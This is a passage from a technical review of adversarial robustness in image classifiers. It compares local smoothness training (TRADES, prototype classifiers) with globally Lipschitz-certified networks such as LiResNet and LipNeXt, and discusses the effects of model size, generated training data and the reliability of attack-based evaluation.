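The MNIST results suggest that local smoothness needs capacity too. Yang's group used one network with two convolutional layers and another with four. Raising the penalty weight β from 1 to 6 made both smoother. In the larger network, clean accuracy stayed at 99.6% and accuracy under attack rose from 98.1% to 98.7%. In the smaller one, clean accuracy fell from 99.3% to 97.5% and accuracy under attack fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. Its training accuracy also fell, to 97.5%, so it could not fit the data as well under the stronger penalty.

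### Too little smoothness or poor generalization

Since separated classes allow a classifier to be both robust and accurate, Yang's group looked for the cause of the lost accuracy in the training methods. They suggest that some methods do not make the network smooth enough near the data, while the rest do but produce networks that generalize badly. The first explanation fits ordinary training and the gradient and linearity penalties.

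On CIFAR-10, TRADES loses clean accuracy mainly because the network generalizes less well. With β = 6, the network classified 98.9% of its training images correctly, compared with 100% after ordinary training. Its clean test accuracy fell by 9.4 points, of which 1.1 came from this poorer fit and 8.3 from a wider gap between training and test accuracy.

Another experiment also suggests that the network was large enough to fit the data. The group trained the same architecture with access to the test images, and it classified 100% of them correctly and 99.99% under PGD attack. Because the network had seen the answers, this result doesn't show that it could be robust on new images, which is a much stronger requirement than fitting known ones.

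To improve generalization, the group added dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. They used a rate of 0.2 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on SVHN.

| Dataset and training | Dropout | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Estimated local constant | Gap under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, TRADES, β = 6 | no | 84.5% | 48.6% | 13.1 | 42.7 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES, β = 6 | yes | 84.7% | 52.3% | 8.1 | 26.5 |
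| CIFAR-10, adversarial | no | 83.5% | 43.5% | 26.2 | 49.9 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | yes | 85.2% | 43.1% | 31.6 | 44.1 |
| SVHN, TRADES, β = 3 | no | 91.9% | 54.4% | 10.2 | 33.3 |
| SVHN, TRADES, β = 3 | yes | 94.0% | 62.4% | 5.0 | 7.9 |

On SVHN, dropout brought TRADES within 2.7 points of the clean accuracy of ordinary training with dropout. On CIFAR-10, it made TRADES more robust, but the network with β = 6 remained 9.2 points behind ordinary training. Dropout also raised the clean accuracy of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network while making it steeper, so better generalization did not always accompany greater smoothness.

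Each of these figures comes from a single run, so small differences may be chance. Yang's group also used no weight decay, a standard way to reduce overfitting. Zhang's group, using a similar network and their own training recipe, had reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% under a longer PGD attack, 8 points more than Yang's group measured for TRADES with the same β. Some of the poor generalization in the table may therefore come from the recipe Yang's group used.

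### Smooth at the training images, steep at new ones

A network can be perfectly smooth around every training image and still have no robustness on new images. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2023) proves this by construction. Li and Li start with an accurate classifier that is easy to fool, then replace its output with the correct label within distance ε of each training image and leave it unchanged elsewhere.

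The patched classifier is constant in every ball, so its local Lipschitz constant at each training image is zero and no attack within ε succeeds there. On a new image outside the balls, it gives the same output as the original classifier, so it is just as accurate there and nearly as easy to fool. For n training images with d pixel values each, a ReLU network can approximate the patched classifier with about nd more parameters than the original needs, up to logarithmic factors. Robustness on new images may require exponentially many parameters. A training loss computed only near the training images cannot distinguish the patched classifier from one that is also robust on new images.

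Trained networks fall between these extremes. In Yang's experiment, adversarial training gave 93.5% accuracy under attack on the training images and 43.5% on the test images. About half of the robustness did not carry over to the test images, but the patched version of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network would have had almost no robustness on new images. Li and Li prove that a two-layer convolutional network, adversarially trained on a simplified kind of data, becomes robust at its training points by memorizing them instead of learning a robust rule.

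### Random neighbours and prototypes

Picking the neighbour at random instead takes less compute. Zhang and colleagues tested an older method that does this by adding Gaussian noise to each image and penalizing the change in output. On CIFAR-10 it kept 94.6% clean accuracy but had only 0.15% accuracy under attack. Random directions are rarely close to the steepest one. In 3,072 dimensions, a random step changes a linear function by only about 1/55 as much as a step of the same length along the gradient.

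*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, from June 2026, also uses random neighbours, but in a prototype classifier, which stores a few example images for each class and gives an input the label of the closest one. Pixel distance is a poor measure of similarity between photographs, so Khan, Gehring and Paaßen pass every image through a network φ and compare the outputs, called embeddings. If the input's embedding is at distance a from the nearest prototype of the correct class and distance b from the nearest prototype of any other class, it can move any distance less than (b − a)/2 without changing the label. If φ has a local Lipschitz constant of at most L, the input itself can therefore move any distance less than (b − a)/(2L).

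To keep φ smooth, they add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each training image x, which gives a neighbour x′, and charge the penalty

λ · max(0, ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖² − L²‖x − x′‖²).

The penalty is zero if φ multiplies the distance between the two points by at most L. The group chose L = 0.032 and λ = 10 for all datasets, with σ = 0.1 for MNIST and 0.03 for CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes. The method needs one extra forward pass for each batch, whereas adversarial training needs several forward and backward passes for every image.

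The results were best on MNIST. The penalty raised the prototype classifier's clean accuracy from 97.8% to 98.1%. When PGD could change each pixel by up to 0.2, the penalized classifier kept about 53% accuracy, while every network trained without the penalty fell to nearly zero. A separate attack searched for the smallest change that would alter the label, and the penalty raised the average Euclidean size of the changes it found from 1.57 to 2.93. TRADES, with a larger network, kept 96% accuracy on MNIST even when PGD could change each pixel by up to 0.3.

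On CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered the prototype classifier's clean accuracy from 79.2% to 76.5%, and the average smallest change that fooled it stayed at 0.194. On Imagenette, clean accuracy fell from 76.4% to 67.2%. The average smallest change rose from 0.387 to 0.414, but this rise was smaller than the variation between runs. The type of classifier mattered more than the penalty in most of these tests. For linear classifiers on CIFAR-10, the paper reports a clear benefit against small attacks in one place and no benefit in another.

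### How far a random neighbour can mislead

Khan's group found that, with λ = 10, 25% of sampled neighbour pairs on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 broke the limit. On CIFAR-10, φ stretched distances by an average factor of 0.081, about 2.5 times L. Raising λ to 100 reduced violations on CIFAR-10 to 40% but lowered clean accuracy to 67.0%. With the same setting, clean accuracy on Imagenette was only 30.7%.

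On MNIST, the average stretch factor was 0.028, below the chosen L, but the stretch in the steepest direction must be larger. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and its embedding has 16 numbers, so if φ is roughly linear over the distance to the neighbour, its largest stretch is between 7 and 28 times the typical stretch in a random direction. The local constant would then be between 0.2 and 0.8, at least six times L, and a radius calculated from L would be too large by the same factor. The group say that their radius is not certified.

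The neighbours used in the penalty are also rather far from the data. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 on 784 pixels nearly always has a Euclidean length close to 2.8, so the penalty almost never tests a nearer point. But the attack changed the standard prototype classifier's answer by moving inputs an average of 1.57 in the direction it found.

A small stretch factor also doesn't guarantee a large radius. The network can lower the penalty partly by shrinking all its embeddings, which leaves every radius unchanged, just as rescaling a classifier's scores does. In the group's tests, L = 0.032 behaved almost exactly like L = 0, which penalizes any change in the embedding.

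### What the attacks can establish

A successful attack proves that a network is not robust at that image, but an attack can also fail where the network is not robust. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, and how close the two are depends on the attack.

When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of PGD steps from 20 to 1,000, the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 network under attack fell only from 56.6% to 56.4%. More PGD steps would probably find few further errors, though another kind of search might find more. Yang's group repeated their tests with a stronger attack that targets each wrong class in turn. Accuracy fell from 48.6% to 46.1% for TRADES with β = 6, and from 22.1% to 14.6% for the local linearity penalty. The most robust methods kept the same ranking, but both attacks follow gradients.

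This matters because TRADES trains against a gradient search. The network can reduce the penalty by becoming smoother, or by making its gradients point in unhelpful directions so that the search misses the worst neighbour. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) shows that the second outcome does occur. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings and different random seeds. One normal run had 24.4% accuracy under PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack, which includes an attack that uses no gradients. Another run had 28.7% under PGD but only 10.4% under AutoAttack.

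With β = 3 and batches of 256 images, seven of ten runs failed in this way, while none did with β = 6. Failures were much rarer on CIFAR-10, with one in six runs at β = 1 and none at β = 3 or 6. Yang's CIFAR-10 results for the larger values of β are therefore probably sound, but those runs used batches of only 64 images, and smaller batches made failures more common on CIFAR-100. Yang's estimates of the local constant also rely on gradients, so a network with misleading gradients would look smoother than it is.

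The evidence for the prototype classifiers is weaker. Khan's group used three gradient-based attacks with a single random start and left AutoAttack for later work. In an early experiment, they mistakenly let the attack optimize a loss that included the smoothness penalty, which made the classifier look much more robust than it was. They cite a test of 49 published defences in which AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one, and more than 10 points lower for 13.

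## Whether larger models and more data make up for a global bound

If a global bound uses up capacity, a larger network should win back some of the lost accuracy. The law of robustness points the same way, since it requires far more parameters for a smooth fit than for an ordinary one. For years, though, enlarging certified networks helped little. The GloRo and local-bound networks of 2021 had about 2 million parameters and certified about 60% of CIFAR-10 test images at radius 36/255. By early 2023 the largest certified networks had 236 million parameters, and the best of them reached 65.8%. (Certified accuracies below refer to radius 36/255 unless the text names another.)

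### Depth that did not help

*Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) traced part of the problem to residual blocks. Such a block computes x + g(x), where g is a few layers. If g has a Lipschitz constant of at most K, the usual bound on the block's constant is 1 + K. This bound is exact only if the input that g stretches most keeps its direction, which is unlikely in many dimensions.

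In their architecture, LiResNet, g is a single convolution with no activation. The block x + Conv(x) is then also a convolution, so power iteration can estimate its spectral norm directly. MaxMin activations sit between the blocks. The group trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with the same loss and 256 channels, and measured their certified accuracy.

| Blocks | Plain convolutions | Ordinary residual blocks | LiResNet |
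|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64.0% | 60.3% | 65.5% |
| 12 | 59.2% | 60.0% | 66.3% |
| 18 | did not converge | 60.1% | 66.6% |

A LiResNet block can be rewritten as one convolution, so the plain network can represent the same functions. The 7-point difference at 12 blocks therefore comes from training, not capacity.

The group also replaced GloRo's loss, which penalizes only the strongest competing class, with their EMMA loss, which penalizes all competing classes at once. Under GloRo's loss, the strongest competing class changed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of Tiny ImageNet images early in training. EMMA also sets the radius for each image to what the network can already certify, up to the target. Switching to EMMA added 0.1 to 1.5 points.

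LiResNet soon plateaued too. Doubling the depth from 18 to 36 blocks added 0.3 points on CIFAR-10, and making a 12-block network eight times as wide added 2.3. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and much larger photographs, a network of 86 million parameters reached 45.6% clean and 35.0% certified accuracy, the first deterministic certificates at that scale.

### Wide layers at the end

*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* attributes the plateau to looseness in the Lipschitz bound that multiplies from block to block, which over-regularizes very deep networks. It instead added capacity near the output, in eight fully connected layers of 2,048 neurons each. These layers hold about 34 million weights and raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.0% to 73.4%, but eight more added only 0.3 points. Making the fully connected layers orthogonal added 2.2 points without any new parameters,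 and a better supply of artificial training images added another 2.5, bringing certified accuracy to 78.1%.

Size accounted for less than half of that improvement, and its effect depended on the data. Without artificial images, the enlarged network certified 69.2%, compared with 66.9% for the original LiResNet. When both were trained on an equal mix of real and artificial images, they certified 75.6% and 70.1%. The extra layers therefore added about 2 points with the original data and more than 5 with the larger set, though these gains also include the effect of switching to orthogonal layers.

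### How LipNeXt keeps its weights orthogonal

Orthogonal layers give tight bounds but are expensive to train. Most earlier methods compute each orthogonal matrix from unconstrained numbers at every step, often with a matrix inverse or a Fourier transform. LipNeXt, which Hu, Hu and Fredrikson published in January 2026, starts with an orthogonal matrix X and updates it by multiplication:

X_new = X · exp(A).

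Here A is a small matrix computed from the gradient. It is skew-symmetric, meaning that its transpose is −A. The transpose of exp(A) is then exp(−A), which is also the inverse of exp(A), so exp(A) is orthogonal and so is the product. In two dimensions, the update rotates X by a small angle.

The exact exponential is slow to compute, but training a large network takes small steps, so LipNeXt uses an approximation. It computes I + A + A²/2 for the smallest steps and adds one or two more terms for larger ones. With a rotation of 0.03 radians, the three-term formula stretches vectors by about one part in ten million. These errors accumulate, so after each pass through the data the optimizer replaces X with the nearest orthogonal matrix. Every few steps, it also undoes half of its recent movement to stabilize training. Removing either safeguard lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than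 1 point.

LipNeXt also has no convolutions. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson state that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift of the image. Their proof assumes a step it needs to establish, and the result can fail for kernels as large as the image. For small kernels, the result follows from considering two images that each have one nonzero pixel, in different places. These images are perpendicular, so a distance-preserving map must keep them perpendicular. Each output is a shifted copy of the kernel. If the kernel had several nonzero entries, the two pixels could be placed so that the copies overlapped at a single point, and the outputs would not be perpendicular.

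Each LipNeXt block therefore works as follows:

1. Add a learned value for each image position, so that the network can tell positions apart.
2. Mix the channels with an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Shift a quarter of the channels by one pixel, a sixteenth in each of four directions, and wrap the edges around.
4. Undo the mixing with the transpose of R.
5. Apply a second orthogonal matrix and a bias, then take the absolute value of three quarters of the channels.

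Removing the shifts lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 53.6%, and shifting every channel lowered it to 67.4%. Replacing the activation with MaxMin lowered it only to 72.7%.

### Results up to two billion parameters

The table compares LipNeXt with BRONet, a 2025 network that builds orthogonal convolutions through Fourier transforms. "Added images" are images generated by a diffusion model.

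| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Added images | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% |
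| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 million | no | 54.3% | 40.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 53.3% | 41.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 57.4% | 44.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 62.1% | 51.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | BRONet | 75 million | no | 41.2% | 29.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 42.5% | 32.0% |
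| Tiny ImageNet | LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% |

At roughly equal size, LipNeXt's design added 0.6 points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, 1.1 on CIFAR-100 and 3.0 on Tiny ImageNet. Quadrupling the parameters then added another 2.0, 2.8 and 3.0 points, respectively. On ImageNet, training with artificial images brought BRONet within half a point of a LipNeXt more than twenty times its size. The larger network is still practical to train, since a pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for the billion-parameter LipNeXt and 10.5 minutes for BRONet.

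The largest reported gain is at radius 1 on ImageNet, where the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt certified 22.4% of images and LiResNet certified 14.2%. Clean accuracy differed even more, at 41.0% for LipNeXt and 18.8% for LiResNet. However, the networks differ in training as well as size. LiResNet's published recipe raises the training radius to twice the test radius, while LipNeXt's raises it to only 1.5 times, and the smaller training radius could explain part of the gap in clean accuracy.

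Brau and colleagues caution that LipNeXt's certificates rely on a Lipschitz constant of 1, which depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline because the model trains with reduced-precision numbers. They report no false certificates for LipNeXt, but they also report no formal check like the one that exposed flaws in GloRo's code.

### Size varied alone

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson also ran the experiment most important to the capacity argument, varying only the width while keeping the design, the 32 blocks and the data fixed. They used 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1.

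| Width | Parameters, roughly | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 64 million | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 1,456 | 130 million | 43.5% | 24.5% |
| 2,048 | 256 million | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 2,896 | 512 million | 48.5% | 28.2% |
| 4,096 | 1 billion | 51.7% | 30.0% |

Each doubling of the parameter count added between 1.6 and 2.0 points of certified accuracy, with no sign of levelling off. On all 1,000 classes, going from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 points at radius 1 and 0.9 at radius 36/255. These gains are smaller, but the task is different, so it is unclear whether the benefit of adding parameters is starting to shrink.

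Depth seems to help less. At width 2,048, going from 16 to 32 blocks added 1.5 points, the next doubling added 0.7, and 128 blocks did no better than 64. But the paper reports that the same 128-block network certified 26.8% in this experiment and 28.9% in another that compared networks of a billion parameters. The paper doesn't explain this difference, which is larger than the gain from a typical doubling, so the plateau beyond 64 blocks may not be real.

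On CIFAR-10, a larger network did not help at every radius. Without artificial images, going from 64 to 256 million parameters lowered certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. With further scaling, clean accuracy kept rising but certified accuracy fell, which Hu, Hu and Fredrikson attribute to overfitting on a small dataset.

### Fitting the training set is not the obstacle

In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) argue that networks usually overfit on CIFAR-10, meaning that they have enough capacity for the training images but need more of them. They trained an eight-layer fully connected network with Lipschitz constant 1 for 3,000 epochs without data augmentation. It certified almost every training image at radius 1, about seven times the usual 36/255, but did far worse on test images. A convolutional network trained with augmentation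 certified 93% of training images and 62% of test images at radius 36/255.

These results conflict with *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, which states that LiResNet could not overfit CIFAR-10. Training time probably explains much of the conflict, since LiResNet trained for 800 epochs, and with strong augmentation. Prach and Lampert expect a much larger training set to need larger models, although their networks could fit 50,000 images.

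In training runs on subsets of CIFAR-10, each doubling of the data raised certified accuracy by about 5 points. Smaller subsets got proportionally more epochs, so every run used the same amount of computation. More computation on the same data helped much less, and its benefit flattened out.

Prach and Lampert also proved that robustness can require far more data than accuracy. In their example, every coordinate of an input except the last is randomly +1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination of these values. The last coordinate is a tiny number whose sign gives the label. An ordinary classifier can use that sign to classify every input correctly, but a small perturbation can erase it, so a robust classifier has to learn the rule itself. For n training examples, Prach and Lampert choose enough coordinates for at least 64n combinations. The training set then covers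 at most one combination in 64, the classifier can do no better than chance on the others, and its expected robust accuracy stays below 51%. Li and colleagues used a similar grid to bound the number of parameters rather than the number of examples.

CIFAR-10 has a milder form of the same property. Prach and Lampert split the images into 3,072 principal components, directions ordered by how much the images vary along them, and discarded the first 512, which carry 98% of the variance. An ordinary network trained on the remainder still classified 85% of test images correctly, while a network with Lipschitz constant 1 had almost no certified accuracy. Ordinary networks can therefore rely on signals too weak for any robust classifier to use, whether its smoothness is local or global. Part of the loss in clean accuracy for certified networks must come from giving up these signals.

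### Artificial training images

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers generate more. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that generated images improved four certified models on CIFAR-10, across two ways of measuring the perturbation. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* measures the effect of generated images most directly, because it kept the network fixed and changed only the images.

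| Training images in each batch | CIFAR-10, certified | CIFAR-100, certified |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 69.2% | 39.0% |
| Real and generated, 1:1, older generator | 75.6% | 46.5% |
| Real and generated, 1:3, better generator, filtered | 78.1% | 50.1% |
| Generated only | 75.4% | 47.6% |

Data alone therefore added 8.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 11.1 on CIFAR-100, more than any change in model size did in the LipNeXt experiments at this radius. The images contain some outside information, because the classifier that filtered out the worst 20% had been pretrained on 940 million other photographs.

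Adding the million generated images doubles the training set more than four times, which at 5 points per doubling would have added over 20 points. The actual gain was smaller, so either generated images help less than real ones or the benefit of more data shrinks as the training set grows. Prach and Lampert found that the gains faded when they added generated images without enlarging the network.

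The *Recipe* explains the gain by capacity. Its hypothesis is that generated images help because they are easier on average, so the network uses less of its capacity to memorize outliers and images close to the decision boundary. This is plausible for a network that underfits, but it can't fully explain the gain on CIFAR-10, where Prach and Lampert's networks memorized the real images robustly and still generalized badly.

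### Where certified accuracy stands

Among deterministic results published by January 2026, LipNeXt had the best certified accuracies at 36/255 on CIFAR-10 (81.7%), CIFAR-100 (55.2%) and ImageNet (41.2%). The network from the *Recipe* still led on Tiny ImageNet with 37.0%, because it used generated images and LipNeXt did not. Chiron and colleagues' networks from July 2026 are much smaller and fall well short of LipNeXt's accuracy on CIFAR-10. In their October 2026 tutorial, Brau and colleagues write that generated data is effective but probably cannot be scaled up indefinitely. For comparison, they put the record for uncertified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 74%, from a model trained on 300 million generated images, but that record concerns changes to individual pixel values.

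On CIFAR-10, globally constrained networks now nearly match the clean accuracy of unconstrained ones. LipNeXt's 92.7% is close to the 94% that Prach and Lampert got from an ordinary convolutional network, although LipNeXt is very large and its training included generated images. Prach and Lampert also trained one architecture with Lipschitz constant 1 for either clean or certified accuracy by changing a single setting in the loss. It reached 93.2% clean accuracy with no certified accuracy, or 76.8% clean with 61.7% certified. The constrained layers themselves therefore did not keep clean accuracy low.

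A larger gap remains when there are many classes. Hu, Zou and colleagues trained LiResNet on between 100 and 1,000 ImageNet classes, both ordinarily and for certificates at radius 1. As the number of classes rose from 100 to 1,000, clean accuracy fell by about 10 points for the ordinary network and about 30 for the certified one. A shortage of capacity would produce this pattern, but so would the difficulty of keeping a wide margin between so many classes.

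Randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the image, also imposes a global Lipschitz bound, as Brau and colleagues explain. After a fixed rescaling of its class probabilities, a smoothed classifier has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ over the whole input space, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The base network itself can be arbitrarily steep. The best smoothed classifier listed in the *Recipe* had 91.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and certified 79.3% at radius 0.25, while LipNeXt certified 68.6% at the slightly larger radius of 0.28. So a function can be smooth everywhere and more accurate than today's Lipschitz networks, but smoothing requires thousands of network runs per image and its guarantee is only statistical.

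### What a gain from size can be traced to

The improvement from LiResNet to LipNeXt combines larger networks, tighter layers, a better optimizer and more data, so it can't measure the capacity cost of a global bound. The width experiment isolates size, and its steady gains are what we would expect if a global bound had a capacity cost. But ordinary networks also tend to improve with width, and robustness near the data takes extra parameters too. Linking the gains to the global bound would require comparing that bound with an equally tight local one at several network sizes, to see whether the difference in accuracy shrinks as the networks grow. Hu, Zou and colleagues considered Huang's local method too demanding in time and memory for ImageNet.

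Even that experiment would not show where in input space a wider network uses its extra capacity. The extra neurons could round the level curves near the photographs, as Leino's corner requires, tell similar images apart, or keep the slope gentle across images of static, and certified accuracy could rise in all three cases. One could count the network's linear pieces around real images and around static at each width, but none of these groups reports such a count.
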